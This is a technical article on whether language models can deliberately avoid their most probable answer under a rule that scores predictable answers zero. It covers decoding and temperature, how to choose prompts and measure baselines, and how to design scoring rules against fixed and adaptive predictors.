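# Whether language models can deliberately avoid the most probable answer when predictable answers score zero

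## What it means for a model to leave its most probable continuation

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. To write, the program selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models.

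Suppose a language model is asked to complete "Absence makes the heart grow ..." under a scoring rule that gives zero for predictable answers and points for good, unexpected ones. Can the model deliberately avoid the obvious answer, "fonder"? The question has two readings that are easy to confuse. Only an experiment can settle the first, while under the second the model fails by definition, at least when the answer is one word.

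There was some reason to expect trouble on the first reading too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to reverse sequences of words, a task with one right answer regardless of how probable that answer is as English. The model got 97% right when the correct output was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) included a task based on the proverb itself, called Memo Trap. It asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy", supplies "Absence makes the heart grow", and compares the model's probability for "heavy" with its probability for "fonder". In most of the model families they tried, larger models did worse. Later models behave differently, but these results show a pull toward the more probable continuation.

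### From probabilities to words

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a set of next-token probabilities from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "John took his hat and", the model gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19%, "coat" 13% and "put" 12%, with the remaining 25% spread over all other tokens.

A language model outputs a whole probability distribution, and choosing a word from it is a separate decision, called decoding. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common description of a model as predicting the next best word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would print "left" every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would print "left" in about 31 runs out of 100.

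A setting called temperature moves between the two. It divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, which widens or narrows the gaps between candidates without changing their order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary in which the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1. Its probability rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, and drops to 0.27 at 10, close to an even split. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

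Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then adjusts the base model, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses and then on people's preferences between responses. This can change the model's probabilities greatly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on choosing among 30 integers, and tuning made the choice less even in all 15 pairs. In one small Google model, gemma-3-4b, tuning raised the probability of 17 from slightly below an even share (1/30) to 0.9996.

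Many current models also write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The answer's probabilities then depend partly on that trace.

### Two distributions

The experiment needs two probability distributions from the same model. The baseline distribution, p(answer | prompt), is the probability of each answer given only the prompt. The instructed distribution, p(answer | prompt, rule), is the probability of each answer given both the prompt and the scoring rule. The dominant completion is the answer that has most of the probability in the baseline distribution.

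Here is how the two might look for the proverb, using invented numbers and assuming each answer is a single token.

| Answer | Baseline (no rule) | Instructed (with rule) |
|---|---|---|
| fonder | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| colder | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| forgetful | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| suspicious | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| anything else | 0.026 | 0.20 |

A model with these probabilities follows the rule, and under greedy decoding it prints "colder". Surprisal measures how unexpected an answer is. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability, in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. "Colder" has a surprisal of about 9 bits under the baseline distribution and 1.3 under the instructed one. Adding the rule to the proverb turns a very improbable answer into the most probable one, just as someone who nearly always drives to work will probably take the train when their car is being repaired.

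Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the probability of an expected word before and after adding an instruction not to use it. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and 2,500 prompts that each had one expected word. Many were idioms or proverbs with the last word missing. Of the 903 prompts where the word started at a probability of 0.8 or higher, the model's greedy answer avoided the word in 465 and used it anyway in 438. The word's average probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22 in the first group, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in the second. Rana points out that some of this gap is expected because the groups are defined by whether the answer avoided the word. Still, the two averages were almost the same before the instruction, so a high baseline probability alone did not predict when the model would use the word anyway. Rana's instruction is a simpler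 demand than the scoring rule because it named the forbidden word and offered no points.

To judge whether a model left its most probable continuation, we must first specify that continuation as a baseline, which takes more care than it might seem.

Whether an answer counts as a deviation depends on which model sets the baseline, even when the choice is between two versions of the same model. In one of the pairs in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the base model's most probable number was 17, at 0.178, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. The tuned model therefore deviates from the base model's most probable answer almost every time, even with no rule against predictable answers, but hardly ever deviates from its own.

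The measured shift also depends on how the baseline prompt is worded. Rana kept "Answer with exactly one English word" in both conditions, so that only the prohibition differed. Using the bare idiom as the baseline would have mixed the effect of the prohibition with the effect of the format. The experimenter must also decide which strings count as the same answer. Rana added up the probabilities of a word's different capitalizations, with and without a leading space, and required the word to end there, so that "Parisian" did not count as "Paris". An experimenter who doesn't combine these variants may record "Fonder" as a different answer from "fonder".

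### Why a greedy one-token answer cannot beat its own distribution

On the other reading, "most probable" means most probable given the whole prompt x, including the rule. Greedy decoding outputs the token with the highest p(token | x). If the rule gives that token zero, the output scores zero for any model and any prompt.

Better training cannot help a model pass this rule under greedy decoding, because the token it prints is always its most probable one. If the rule lowers the probability of "fonder" to 0.04, "colder" becomes the top token and scores zero. If a further sentence lowers the probability of "colder", "forgetful" takes its place and scores zero instead. Failing under this rule therefore isn't evidence that the model is rigid. A rule that gives zero to the baseline's top answer avoids this problem, and "colder" passes it.

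On real hardware, the most probable word can change between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a near-tie to explain why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", a model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, and tiny rounding differences between two runs can swap their order. This does not undermine the argument, because each run still prints the word that its own arithmetic ranks highest. The word looks like a deviation only when compared with the other run's numbers.

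With the invented numbers above, sampling from the instructed distribution gives "colder" only 40% of the time, so most draws avoid a zero under a rule that penalizes the top token. The draw is random, but the model determines the odds. A model that put all its probability on one word would always produce that word, while one that spread its probability evenly over twenty good answers would leave any single guess right only 5% of the time.

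Greedy decoding and sampling also give different results in real models. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) gave models sentences such as one about Mary digging a hole, after describing her as either boring or surprising. Calling her surprising made an odd tool like a fork more probable than calling her boring did, but still not more probable than a shovel. When the models completed the sentences themselves, however, their answers became more varied and, with this cue, less typical. This happens because many odd tools together can take a large share of the probability even though no single one overtakes the ordinary tool. If the shovel has a probability of 0.30 and thirty-five other tools have 0.02 each, greedy decoding prints "shovel" every time while 70% of samples are something else, so an experimenter who looked only at greedy output would miss the cue's effect.

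Experimenters can no longer choose the decoding method for many commercial models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that sets a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. Ignoring it is worse for an experiment than rejecting the request, because the experimenter may mistake a sampled run for a greedy one. With such models, the practical approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

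Even greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer when answers are longer than one token, because it picks the most probable token at each step without considering what follows. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that an answer has two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5, so each full answer starting with A has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.95, which gives that answer a probability of 0.38. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it produces an answer with probability 0.30 instead of the one with 0.38. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, accordingly treats greedy decoding as only an approximate search for the most probable sequence.

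Under sampling, length creates the opposite difficulty. Aboulalaâ considers a text whose leading word has probability 0.45 at every step. The chance that a random draw picks the leading word seven times in a row is 0.45⁷, or roughly one in 270. A model that writes whole sentences will therefore almost never produce its single most probable sentence, with or without a rule against it, so nearly every answer counts as avoiding the most probable one. Longer answers have to be compared by kind, such as all those that finish the proverb in the usual way, rather than as exact strings.

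Reasoning adds one more layer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer a to a prompt x as a sum over all the reasoning traces z that might precede it:

m(a | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(a | x, z)

Each term is the probability of a trace times the probability of the answer after that trace. Suppose one trace has probability 0.4 and leads to "colder", while two others have probability 0.3 each and both lead to "forgetful". The most probable trace ends in "colder", but "forgetful" is the more probable answer overall, at 0.6. A model that follows its most probable trace can therefore miss its most probable answer without any randomness. Once the trace is written, though, a greedy one-token answer is the most probable token given the prompt and the trace.

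Reasoning does not always help a model avoid the familiar phrase. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran Memo Trap on models that reason before answering and found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

### Four questions to keep apart

An experiment on the proverb could find that the model almost never answers "fonder" once the rule is present. That would show that the model drops the dominant completion, but it would leave three other questions open.

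One is whether the replacement can be predicted. In the invented table, anyone who has seen the right-hand column would guess "colder" and be right 40% of the time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model for random values, then repeated the request with its most frequent value excluded by name. The model never gave the excluded value, but it moved its probability onto another one. By the baseline that is perfect deviation, yet an observer who had watched a few rounds could still predict the model's next value.

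Another question is whether the rule caused the change. In the baseline column, the model already prints something other than "fonder" in 3% of samples without being asked. A higher temperature would raise that figure without any rule. If there were only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change them to about 0.85 and 0.15. Extra text in the prompt can also shift the probabilities for reasons unrelated to scoring, as the word "surprising" did in the example of Mary and the fork. To show that the rule caused the change, an experimenter has to change only the rule and check whether the answers change too.

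The last question is whether any of this is evidence of agency, meaning that the system in some sense acts in order to score points. That is partly a philosophical dispute, and the first three answers do not settle it. A system that only predicts the next token and one that plans its answer around the score could both produce the right-hand column of the table.

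## Choosing prompts that have one dominant answer

A prompt suits this experiment only if one answer has most of the baseline probability, because otherwise there is no dominant answer to avoid. The prompt must also have other good answers, or a model can avoid the zero only by making a mistake. "The capital of France is ..." has a dominant answer but no good alternative.

Four kinds of material come closer, each with its own weakness.

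| Material | Example (dominant answer) | Why one answer dominates | What the alternatives are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs and famous quotations | No pain, no ... (gain) | The model has memorised the wording | Misquotations, some of them witty |
| Sentences with human norms | The baby's face puckered when she ate something ... (sour) | The meaning narrows the choice | Often sensible, such as "salty" |
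| Repeating symbol patterns | A B A B A ... (B) | One simple rule fits | Usually errors |
| Categories | Name a tree (oak) | Habit | All correct |

### Proverbs, sentences and patterns

The usual way to test whether a model has memorised a proverb is to remove the last word and see whether the model supplies it. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) used this test to sort idioms into memorised and unmemorised sets for each model. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) explains why a correct ending points to memory. Someone who had never met "no pain, no gain" could reasonably finish it with "painkiller" or "medication", so a model that answers "gain" has probably seen the phrase. Results on proverbs may not carry over to other prompts, because departing from a memorised text may be easier or harder than avoiding a preferred answer to a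 prompt like "name a tree".

A memorised ending is also not necessarily the dominant one. For open models, *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) counts an idiom as memorised if the first token of the right word is among the model's five most probable tokens, but a word ranked fifth is no use here. The paper also discards idioms that allow several valid endings, which makes the memory test cleaner but removes the idioms with the best alternatives.

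Sentences with human norms come from psychology, where researchers show many people a sentence with a missing word and record the share who give each answer, known as its cloze probability. Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) collected about 100 answers per sentence for *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*. They asked participants for the first word that came to mind, "not the most interesting response", which is nearly the opposite of what the scoring rule rewards. For the sentence about the baby, 94% of people wrote "sour". For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...", only 43% wrote "hive", and 19% wrote "swarm".

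Many normed sentences don't have one dominant answer. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, which covers 619 German sentences, the top answer's share of responses ranges from 5% to 100% and averages 46%. An experimenter has to select the few sentences whose top answer is dominant enough.

Merging variants of the same answer takes more than ignoring capital letters. Peelle and colleagues checked every response by hand and made 3,334 replacements, so that "behive" and "bee hive" count as "beehive". Their table still lists "hive" and "beehive" separately, at 43% and 4%. That is reasonable for research on speech perception, but under a rule against predictable answers, a model that switched from "hive" to "beehive" would score points for essentially the same answer.

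These sentences have an advantage over proverbs because psychologists wrote them for experiments. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) therefore consider them unlikely to appear in the training text of the models they studied. The norms have been online since 2020, however, so newer models may have seen them.

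Symbol patterns avoid memorised text almost entirely, since an experimenter can invent as many as needed. The rule that generates the pattern determines the expected answer, and the model's probabilities then show whether that answer dominates. Several rules can fit the same symbols. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Tokenisation can also allow several valid answers. A model may read "ABABAB" as a few multi-letter chunks, so the next token could be "A", "AB" or "ABAB", all of which continue the pattern. Putting spaces between the symbols usually helps.

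A pattern also places the answer in the prompt. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested 15 small models on sentences whose missing word had appeared earlier in the context. Repeating the word raised its probability, more so in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. B may therefore be probable after "A B A B A" partly because any recent symbol becomes more probable. The larger problem is that an unexpected answer such as C is just wrong unless the task gives the model a reason to break the pattern.

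### Measuring how dominant an answer is

An experimenter who has a model's weights can compute the baseline probabilities directly, including those of tokens too rare to appear in a reasonable number of samples.

The most probable tokens may be only fragments of words. For the sentence about bees, the top five from Pythia-2.8B, a small open base model, include "h" and "was". Jacobs and Grobol suggest that these are the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp", but other words start the same way. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes a related problem. If a model builds "carpet" from the tokens "car" and "pet", then "carpet" can never be more probable than "car", because the probability of "car" includes every word that continues from it. Nair and Oh correct this by multiplying by the probability that a space comes next, which gives the probability of "car" as a whole word.

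Repeated sampling avoids this problem because the experimenter counts whole answers. It also works on any model. Bruckner (2026), who notes that many commercial interfaces return only text, used it to measure 165 models in *One Token Is Enough*. The questions had no obvious answer ("name a random number between 1 and 100"), yet the most common answer made up a median of 71% of responses across combinations of model, question and language. Qwen3-Max gave 42 in all 30 of its English samples.

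Counts have limited precision, however. Suppose a model answers "fonder" 100 times out of 100. Its true rate of giving something else could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no deviation in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all n sampled answers to a prompt are identical, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of other answers is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 100 samples, the exact limit is 2.95%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 samples. With only eight samples, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

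During screening, a prompt whose top answer has a true share of 85% will give that answer in all eight samples 27% of the time. If the experimenter keeps only prompts with eight matching answers, some will have passed by chance, and the measured baseline will be too high. Even a rule with no effect would then seem to cause deviation. Choosing prompts on one batch of samples and estimating the baseline on a new batch avoids this problem.

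Sampling gives little information about rare answers. In the invented table for the proverb, "colder" had a baseline probability of 0.002, so it would be missing from 100 samples about 82% of the time. Its estimated surprisal would then be infinite. Analysts avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small count to every answer.

The rule of three also assumes that the samples are independent. Each needs a new conversation, because Ren and Wang's results imply that an earlier answer in the context can change the next one. Samples would also not be independent if a service stored an answer and replayed it, but Bruckner looked for signs of this and found none. Answers can also depend on which company runs the model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and in 10 of them the answers differed more than they did between the most similar 5% of pairs of different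 models. Baseline samples and samples taken under the scoring rule should therefore come from the same provider.

### The One-Word Census

Prompts that ask for a member of a category have the most thoroughly measured baselines. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short prompts to each of 105 models through OpenRouter, repeating each prompt eight times. Nearly all had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh requested temperature 1, used a new conversation each time, merged plurals and spelling variants, and compared answers by exact match. The October 2026 version has 78,348 valid answers.

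In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. The top answer's median share was 58%, and it fell to 23% for virtues, where "honesty" led. When the prompt was only "Pick a word," with no category, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Word frequency alone does not explain which answer is most popular. Of the answers models gave in each category, the top one was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but of the 828 answers for vegetables, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato".

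Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal under the pooled answers of all the other models:

s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here count(a) is how often the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. The added 1 is the smoothing. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, of which 790 were "oak", and the category has 15 distinct answers. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/847), or 0.1 bits, while a tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/847), or 9.7 bits.

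Models' average scores across all their answers ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Heavily post-trained assistants from the major labs gave the most conventional answers. The ranking barely changed when Parikh removed each model's relatives from the comparison (rank correlation of 0.993). When models didn't give the top answer, they mostly gave the same runner-up.

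The census is a good source of candidate prompts, but each model still needs its own baseline, because its dominant answer may differ from the pool's. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs, while the pool's answers were "cheddar" and "apple". If an experimenter took "cheddar" as the dominant answer, Fable 5 would appear to deviate every time, even without a scoring rule. A rule that worked perfectly might then move it from "gouda" to "cheddar" and be counted as a failure.

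A prompt's wording also affects how dominant its top answer is. "Name a gemstone" had one of the weakest top answers in the census, with "diamond" at 30%. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, "diamond" made up 88% of answers. Dropping the one-word limit barely changed the share for "oak", but it replaced Picasso with Vincent van Gogh as the most common painter, presumably because "Picasso" is easier to give in one word.

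### Why human answers cannot supply the baseline

Models differ too much from people for human norms to identify a model's dominant answer, even though norms already exist for thousands of prompts. Jacobs and Grobol found that words chosen by 75% of people had a probability of only about 0.25 in Pythia-2.8B. For the sentence about bees, the model's top token was "swarm" rather than "hive". The human norm would count "swarm" as a deviation, though the model would produce it under greedy decoding. In the earlier *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) found that an even smaller model from the same family ranked people's top answer first only 28% of the time.

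Pythia is an old base model, and newer chat models are not obviously closer to people. They tend to err in the opposite direction, concentrating too much on a few answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), the most common completions of analogies made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Answers from two halves of the same group of people were 0.42 apart. GPT-2's answers were 0.64 from people's, and an early version of ChatGPT's were 0.76 from people's.

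The census makes the same comparison with far newer models. For 20 of its categories, Parikh used older norms from American undergraduates, who had listed as many examples as they could, and counted only each person's first example. Model answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories, with the top answer averaging a 69% share for models and 36% for people. "Oak" was the first tree for 31% of people. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of people but only 3 of 828 model answers. People's answers were more concentrated for countries, where 66% named the United States, which models named twice in 820 answers.

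Listing many examples is a different task from giving one word, and students from around 2004 are a narrow population. The percentages also measure different things. Each person contributes one answer, so a human norm measures how much people agree, while a model's baseline measures how consistently one system repeats itself. Parikh partly addressed this by giving each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the two groups shared a top answer in only 5 categories.

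Human norms are also coarse because, as Nair and Oh note, they typically rest on fewer than 100 responses per context. With 100 responses, the smallest nonzero share an answer can have is 1%, or 6.6 bits of surprisal, so the norms cannot separate a mildly unusual answer from an extremely unusual one.

The endings people wrote are still useful for judging alternatives. If several people wrote "salty" after the sentence about the baby, "salty" is a sensible ending, whatever probability a model assigns it.

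### Where in training the dominant answer appears

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. Parikh sampled such copies 20 times per prompt and scored their answers against those of the 105 models. Lower scores mean more conventional answers.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
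| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

The big drop comes with supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example responses. Part of the drop is an artefact, because a base model continues text and often doesn't answer the question at all. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the base models' probabilities for about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the pool's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, though it made the favourite more probable in the largest model.

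The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at "Pick a word." After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced it to 2%.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the role of fine-tuning by changing the training examples. They trained a base model, Llama-3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. For four of the topics, the trained model still had a favourite image, such as a river for time. Adding one example with an already favoured image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92% of answers. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the river remained the most common image. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. They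 conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining. The census mostly fits that account, although "serendipity" suggests that fine-tuning can sometimes introduce a new favourite.

Category prompts suit chat models better than base models. The answers of the OLMo 3.1 32B base model had an average entropy of 3.19 bits per category, about as spread out as nine equally likely answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the average fell to 1.35 bits, or between two and three equally likely answers. Proverbs or tightly constrained sentences would work better for experiments on a base model.

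### Settings that change the baseline

Even for one model and one prompt, the baseline depends on how the experimenter runs the model. Parikh repeated the census with a requested temperature of zero, which ought to make answers nearly identical from run to run. The spread of answers did not change on 47 of the 105 serving routes, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Parikh counts these routes as not applying the setting. This is less certain for models that almost always repeated themselves at temperature 1, since their spread had little room to fall.

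Reasoning before answering makes the answer more conventional. For the 25 models in the census that allow users to switch reasoning off, average surprisal was 2.10 bits with it off and 1.54 bits with each model's default setting. The default setting gave more conventional answers in 22 of the 25. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a word-fluency task, where turning on Anthropic's thinking mode consistently reduced the variety of answers. If the baseline runs without reasoning and the scoring-rule condition runs with it, this tendency will hide some of the deviation that the rule causes.

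The required output format also affects how varied the answers are. This complicates experiments, because experimenters often request a structured format to make answers easy to record. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) repeated 31 of the census prompts but asked for the answer in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, and "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of the answers to "Pick a word." The top answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. The other three had weak favourites to begin with. For insects, for example, "butterfly" overtook "ant".

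The effect depends on the format. Asking for XML lowered surprisal about as much as asking for JSON, while asking for YAML or CSV had no reliable effect across the full set of prompts. Asking for the answer in square brackets slightly raised surprisal. Forcing the model to produce valid JSON added only 0.03 bits to the effect of asking for it, so the change comes from the model's response to the request rather than from the software that enforces the format.

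The averages don't show that some answers changed completely with the output format. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in all 20 ordinary chat runs and "apple" in all 20 JSON runs. Claude Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a colour in chat but always did in JSON. If only the scoring-rule condition asked for JSON, the rule would appear to have caused the switch to "cerulean". Rana prevents this mistake by keeping the same format instruction in both conditions.

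## Writing a rule under which predictable answers score zero

A rule against predictable answers must specify whose prediction counts, how many points each answer earns and which answers are acceptable. These choices determine the best strategy, so two similarly worded rules can reward opposite behaviour.

### Who does the predicting

The model's own baseline distribution is the predictor that fits the question most directly, but a model may be unable to identify its own usual answers. If Claude Fable 5 avoids "cheddar" as the obvious cheese and gives its own usual answer, "gouda", it scores zero even though it followed the instruction as most readers would understand it.

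Using other models as the predictor, as Parikh's surprisal score does, holds every model to the same standard. Parikh also reports two simpler measures: how often a model's answer differs from the other models' most common answer, and how often no other model gave that answer. A model can score well on all three out of habit, if its usual answers happen to differ from those of other models.

A rule could also use human norms to measure predictability, which can give very different scores. As a fruit, "orange" has a surprisal of 2.8 bits under the student norms Parikh used, but about 8 bits under the models' answers.

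Counting identical answers stops working when answers are longer than a few words, so researchers often ask another model to judge how predictable an answer is. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses a surprise scale from 0 to 100 and reserves the bottom fifth for "the most generic possible response". *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) has a judge rate the surprise in a story from 0 to 5. A judge can recognise that two differently worded endings express the same idea, but its rating is only its own estimate of surprise, which may not match how often anyone gives the answer.

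### Why surprisal needs an acceptability test

The simplest scoring rule gives zero points for the dominant completion and one point for any other acceptable answer. The average score is easy to interpret because it is the share of answers that are acceptable and different from the dominant one. But a slightly unusual answer gets the same score as a very unusual one.

Graded scoring gives more surprising answers more points, and surprisal is the natural measure. Three answers to "Absence makes the heart grow ...", with invented probabilities, show the obvious flaw in using surprisal alone.

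| Answer | Baseline probability | Surprisal (bits) | Acceptability | Surprisal × acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fonder | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| colder | 0.002 | 9.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| glorbit | 0.0000001 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |

Surprisal alone gives the nonsense word more than twice as many points as "colder". Multiplying by acceptability reduces the nonsense word's score to zero and leaves the other two scores unchanged. "Fonder" still earns 0.04, so for predictable answers to score exactly zero, the rule also needs a cut-off, such as no points for any answer with a baseline probability above one half.

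Real models produce the same problem in a milder form. In Parikh's census, 32% of the answers from Phi-4, the top scorer, came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather, did not belong to the category. A score without an acceptability test would count those errors as original answers.

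Psychologists who study creativity also use two criteria, originality and usefulness. *A New Perspective on the Multidimensionality of Divergent Thinking Tasks* describes these as the two defining characteristics of creativity. Researchers score originality by how uncommon, remote or clever an idea is.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, built a similar product into a test in which models fill blanks in a story. Each blank comes with a requirement. For example, the answer to "My brain is not normal; its main symptom is ..." must explain what is wrong with the narrator's brain. The score for each blank is

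score = satisfy × (1 + surprise)

Under this formula, an answer that doesn't meet the requirement scores zero, however surprising it is. An obvious answer that meets the requirement keeps its base score because of the 1 in the bracket, so "fonder" would still earn a point. Removing the 1 makes predictable answers score zero.

Adding the two ratings would not work, because a high rating for surprise could then make up for a low rating for sense. If both ratings run from 0 to 1 and the score is their average, a surprising answer that makes no sense earns 0.5, the same as a sensible answer that everyone expects. Zou and Xu raise a similar objection to scoring guides that add up separate ratings.

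Some judges combine several criteria into one rating. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the judge rates originality, variety and validity together from 1 to 5, with the instruction that impossible uses do not count as creative. This excludes nonsense, but a low rating could mean that the uses were impossible or merely ordinary. An experiment on predictability needs to distinguish the two, so it should record surprise and acceptability as separate scores.

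Multiplication can still favor a less acceptable answer if acceptability has intermediate values and surprisal has no upper limit. A half-acceptable answer with 20 bits of surprisal would score 10 and beat "colder", which scores 9. A yes-or-no acceptability test prevents this, and a cap on surprisal limits it.

For the proverb, the test might require an adjective that makes a grammatical sentence and says something understandable about absence. "Colder" passes easily. "Taller" is grammatical but hard to make sense of, and the experimenter has to decide whether to accept such answers before seeing any model's responses. The decision also affects the number of acceptable answers, which limits how well any model can do against a predictor that learns.

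### Fixed and adaptive predictors

Suppose scoring is all-or-nothing and the model gives only acceptable answers. Let q(a) be the probability that it gives answer a under the rule.

A fixed predictor knows only the baseline distribution, so it always guesses the dominant completion, d. The model scores zero when it gives d and one otherwise:

expected score = 1 − q(d)

A model that answers "colder" every time never gives "fonder", so it scores 1 every time. It needs no randomness and only one alternative.

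An adaptive predictor also knows q, the probabilities of the model's answers under the rule, although it does not know which answer the model will produce on a given try. Its best single guess is the model's most common answer:

expected score = 1 − max q(a)

The model that always says "colder" now scores zero. A model scores higher the less often it gives its most common answer. If there are m acceptable answers, their probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/m. It equals 1/m only when all m answers are equally likely. The best policy is therefore to choose among them uniformly at random, which scores 1 − 1/m.

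If the predictor has k guesses, it names the k most probable answers. Their average probability is at least the average over all m acceptable answers, which is 1/m, so their total probability is at least k/m. The model's expected score is therefore at most 1 − k/m, which it achieves by choosing uniformly. With five acceptable answers, the best expected score is 0.8 against one guess and 0.6 against two.

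The predictor can hold the model to this limit without access to q. If it picks k of the m acceptable answers at random, it is right with probability k/m, whatever the model does. So no policy can guarantee more than 1 − k/m, and the uniform policy guarantees exactly that.

If all the answers in the invented instructed distribution for the proverb are acceptable, the model scores 0.96 against the fixed predictor, which guesses "fonder", and 0.60 against an adaptive predictor, which guesses "colder". With three guesses, the adaptive predictor can also guess "forgetful" and "suspicious", which lowers the model's score to 0.24.

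Graded scoring leads to the same two strategies. Against a fixed predictor, the expected score is an average of the answers' baseline surprisals, weighted by how often the model gives them. The model maximises it by always giving the most surprising acceptable answer. Against an adaptive predictor, each answer earns its surprisal under q:

expected score = −Σ q(a) log₂ q(a)

This is the entropy of the model's answers. Its maximum is log₂ m bits, reached when all m answers are equally likely. For five answers, the maximum is 2.3 bits.

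Scoring against an adaptive predictor does not specifically penalize the dominant completion. If "fonder" is one of the five acceptable answers, the best policy still gives it a fifth of the time. An experimenter who wants the model to avoid "fonder" and also be hard to predict can give zero both for "fonder" and for any answer the predictor guesses. The best policy is then to choose uniformly among the other four answers, which earns 0.75 on average.

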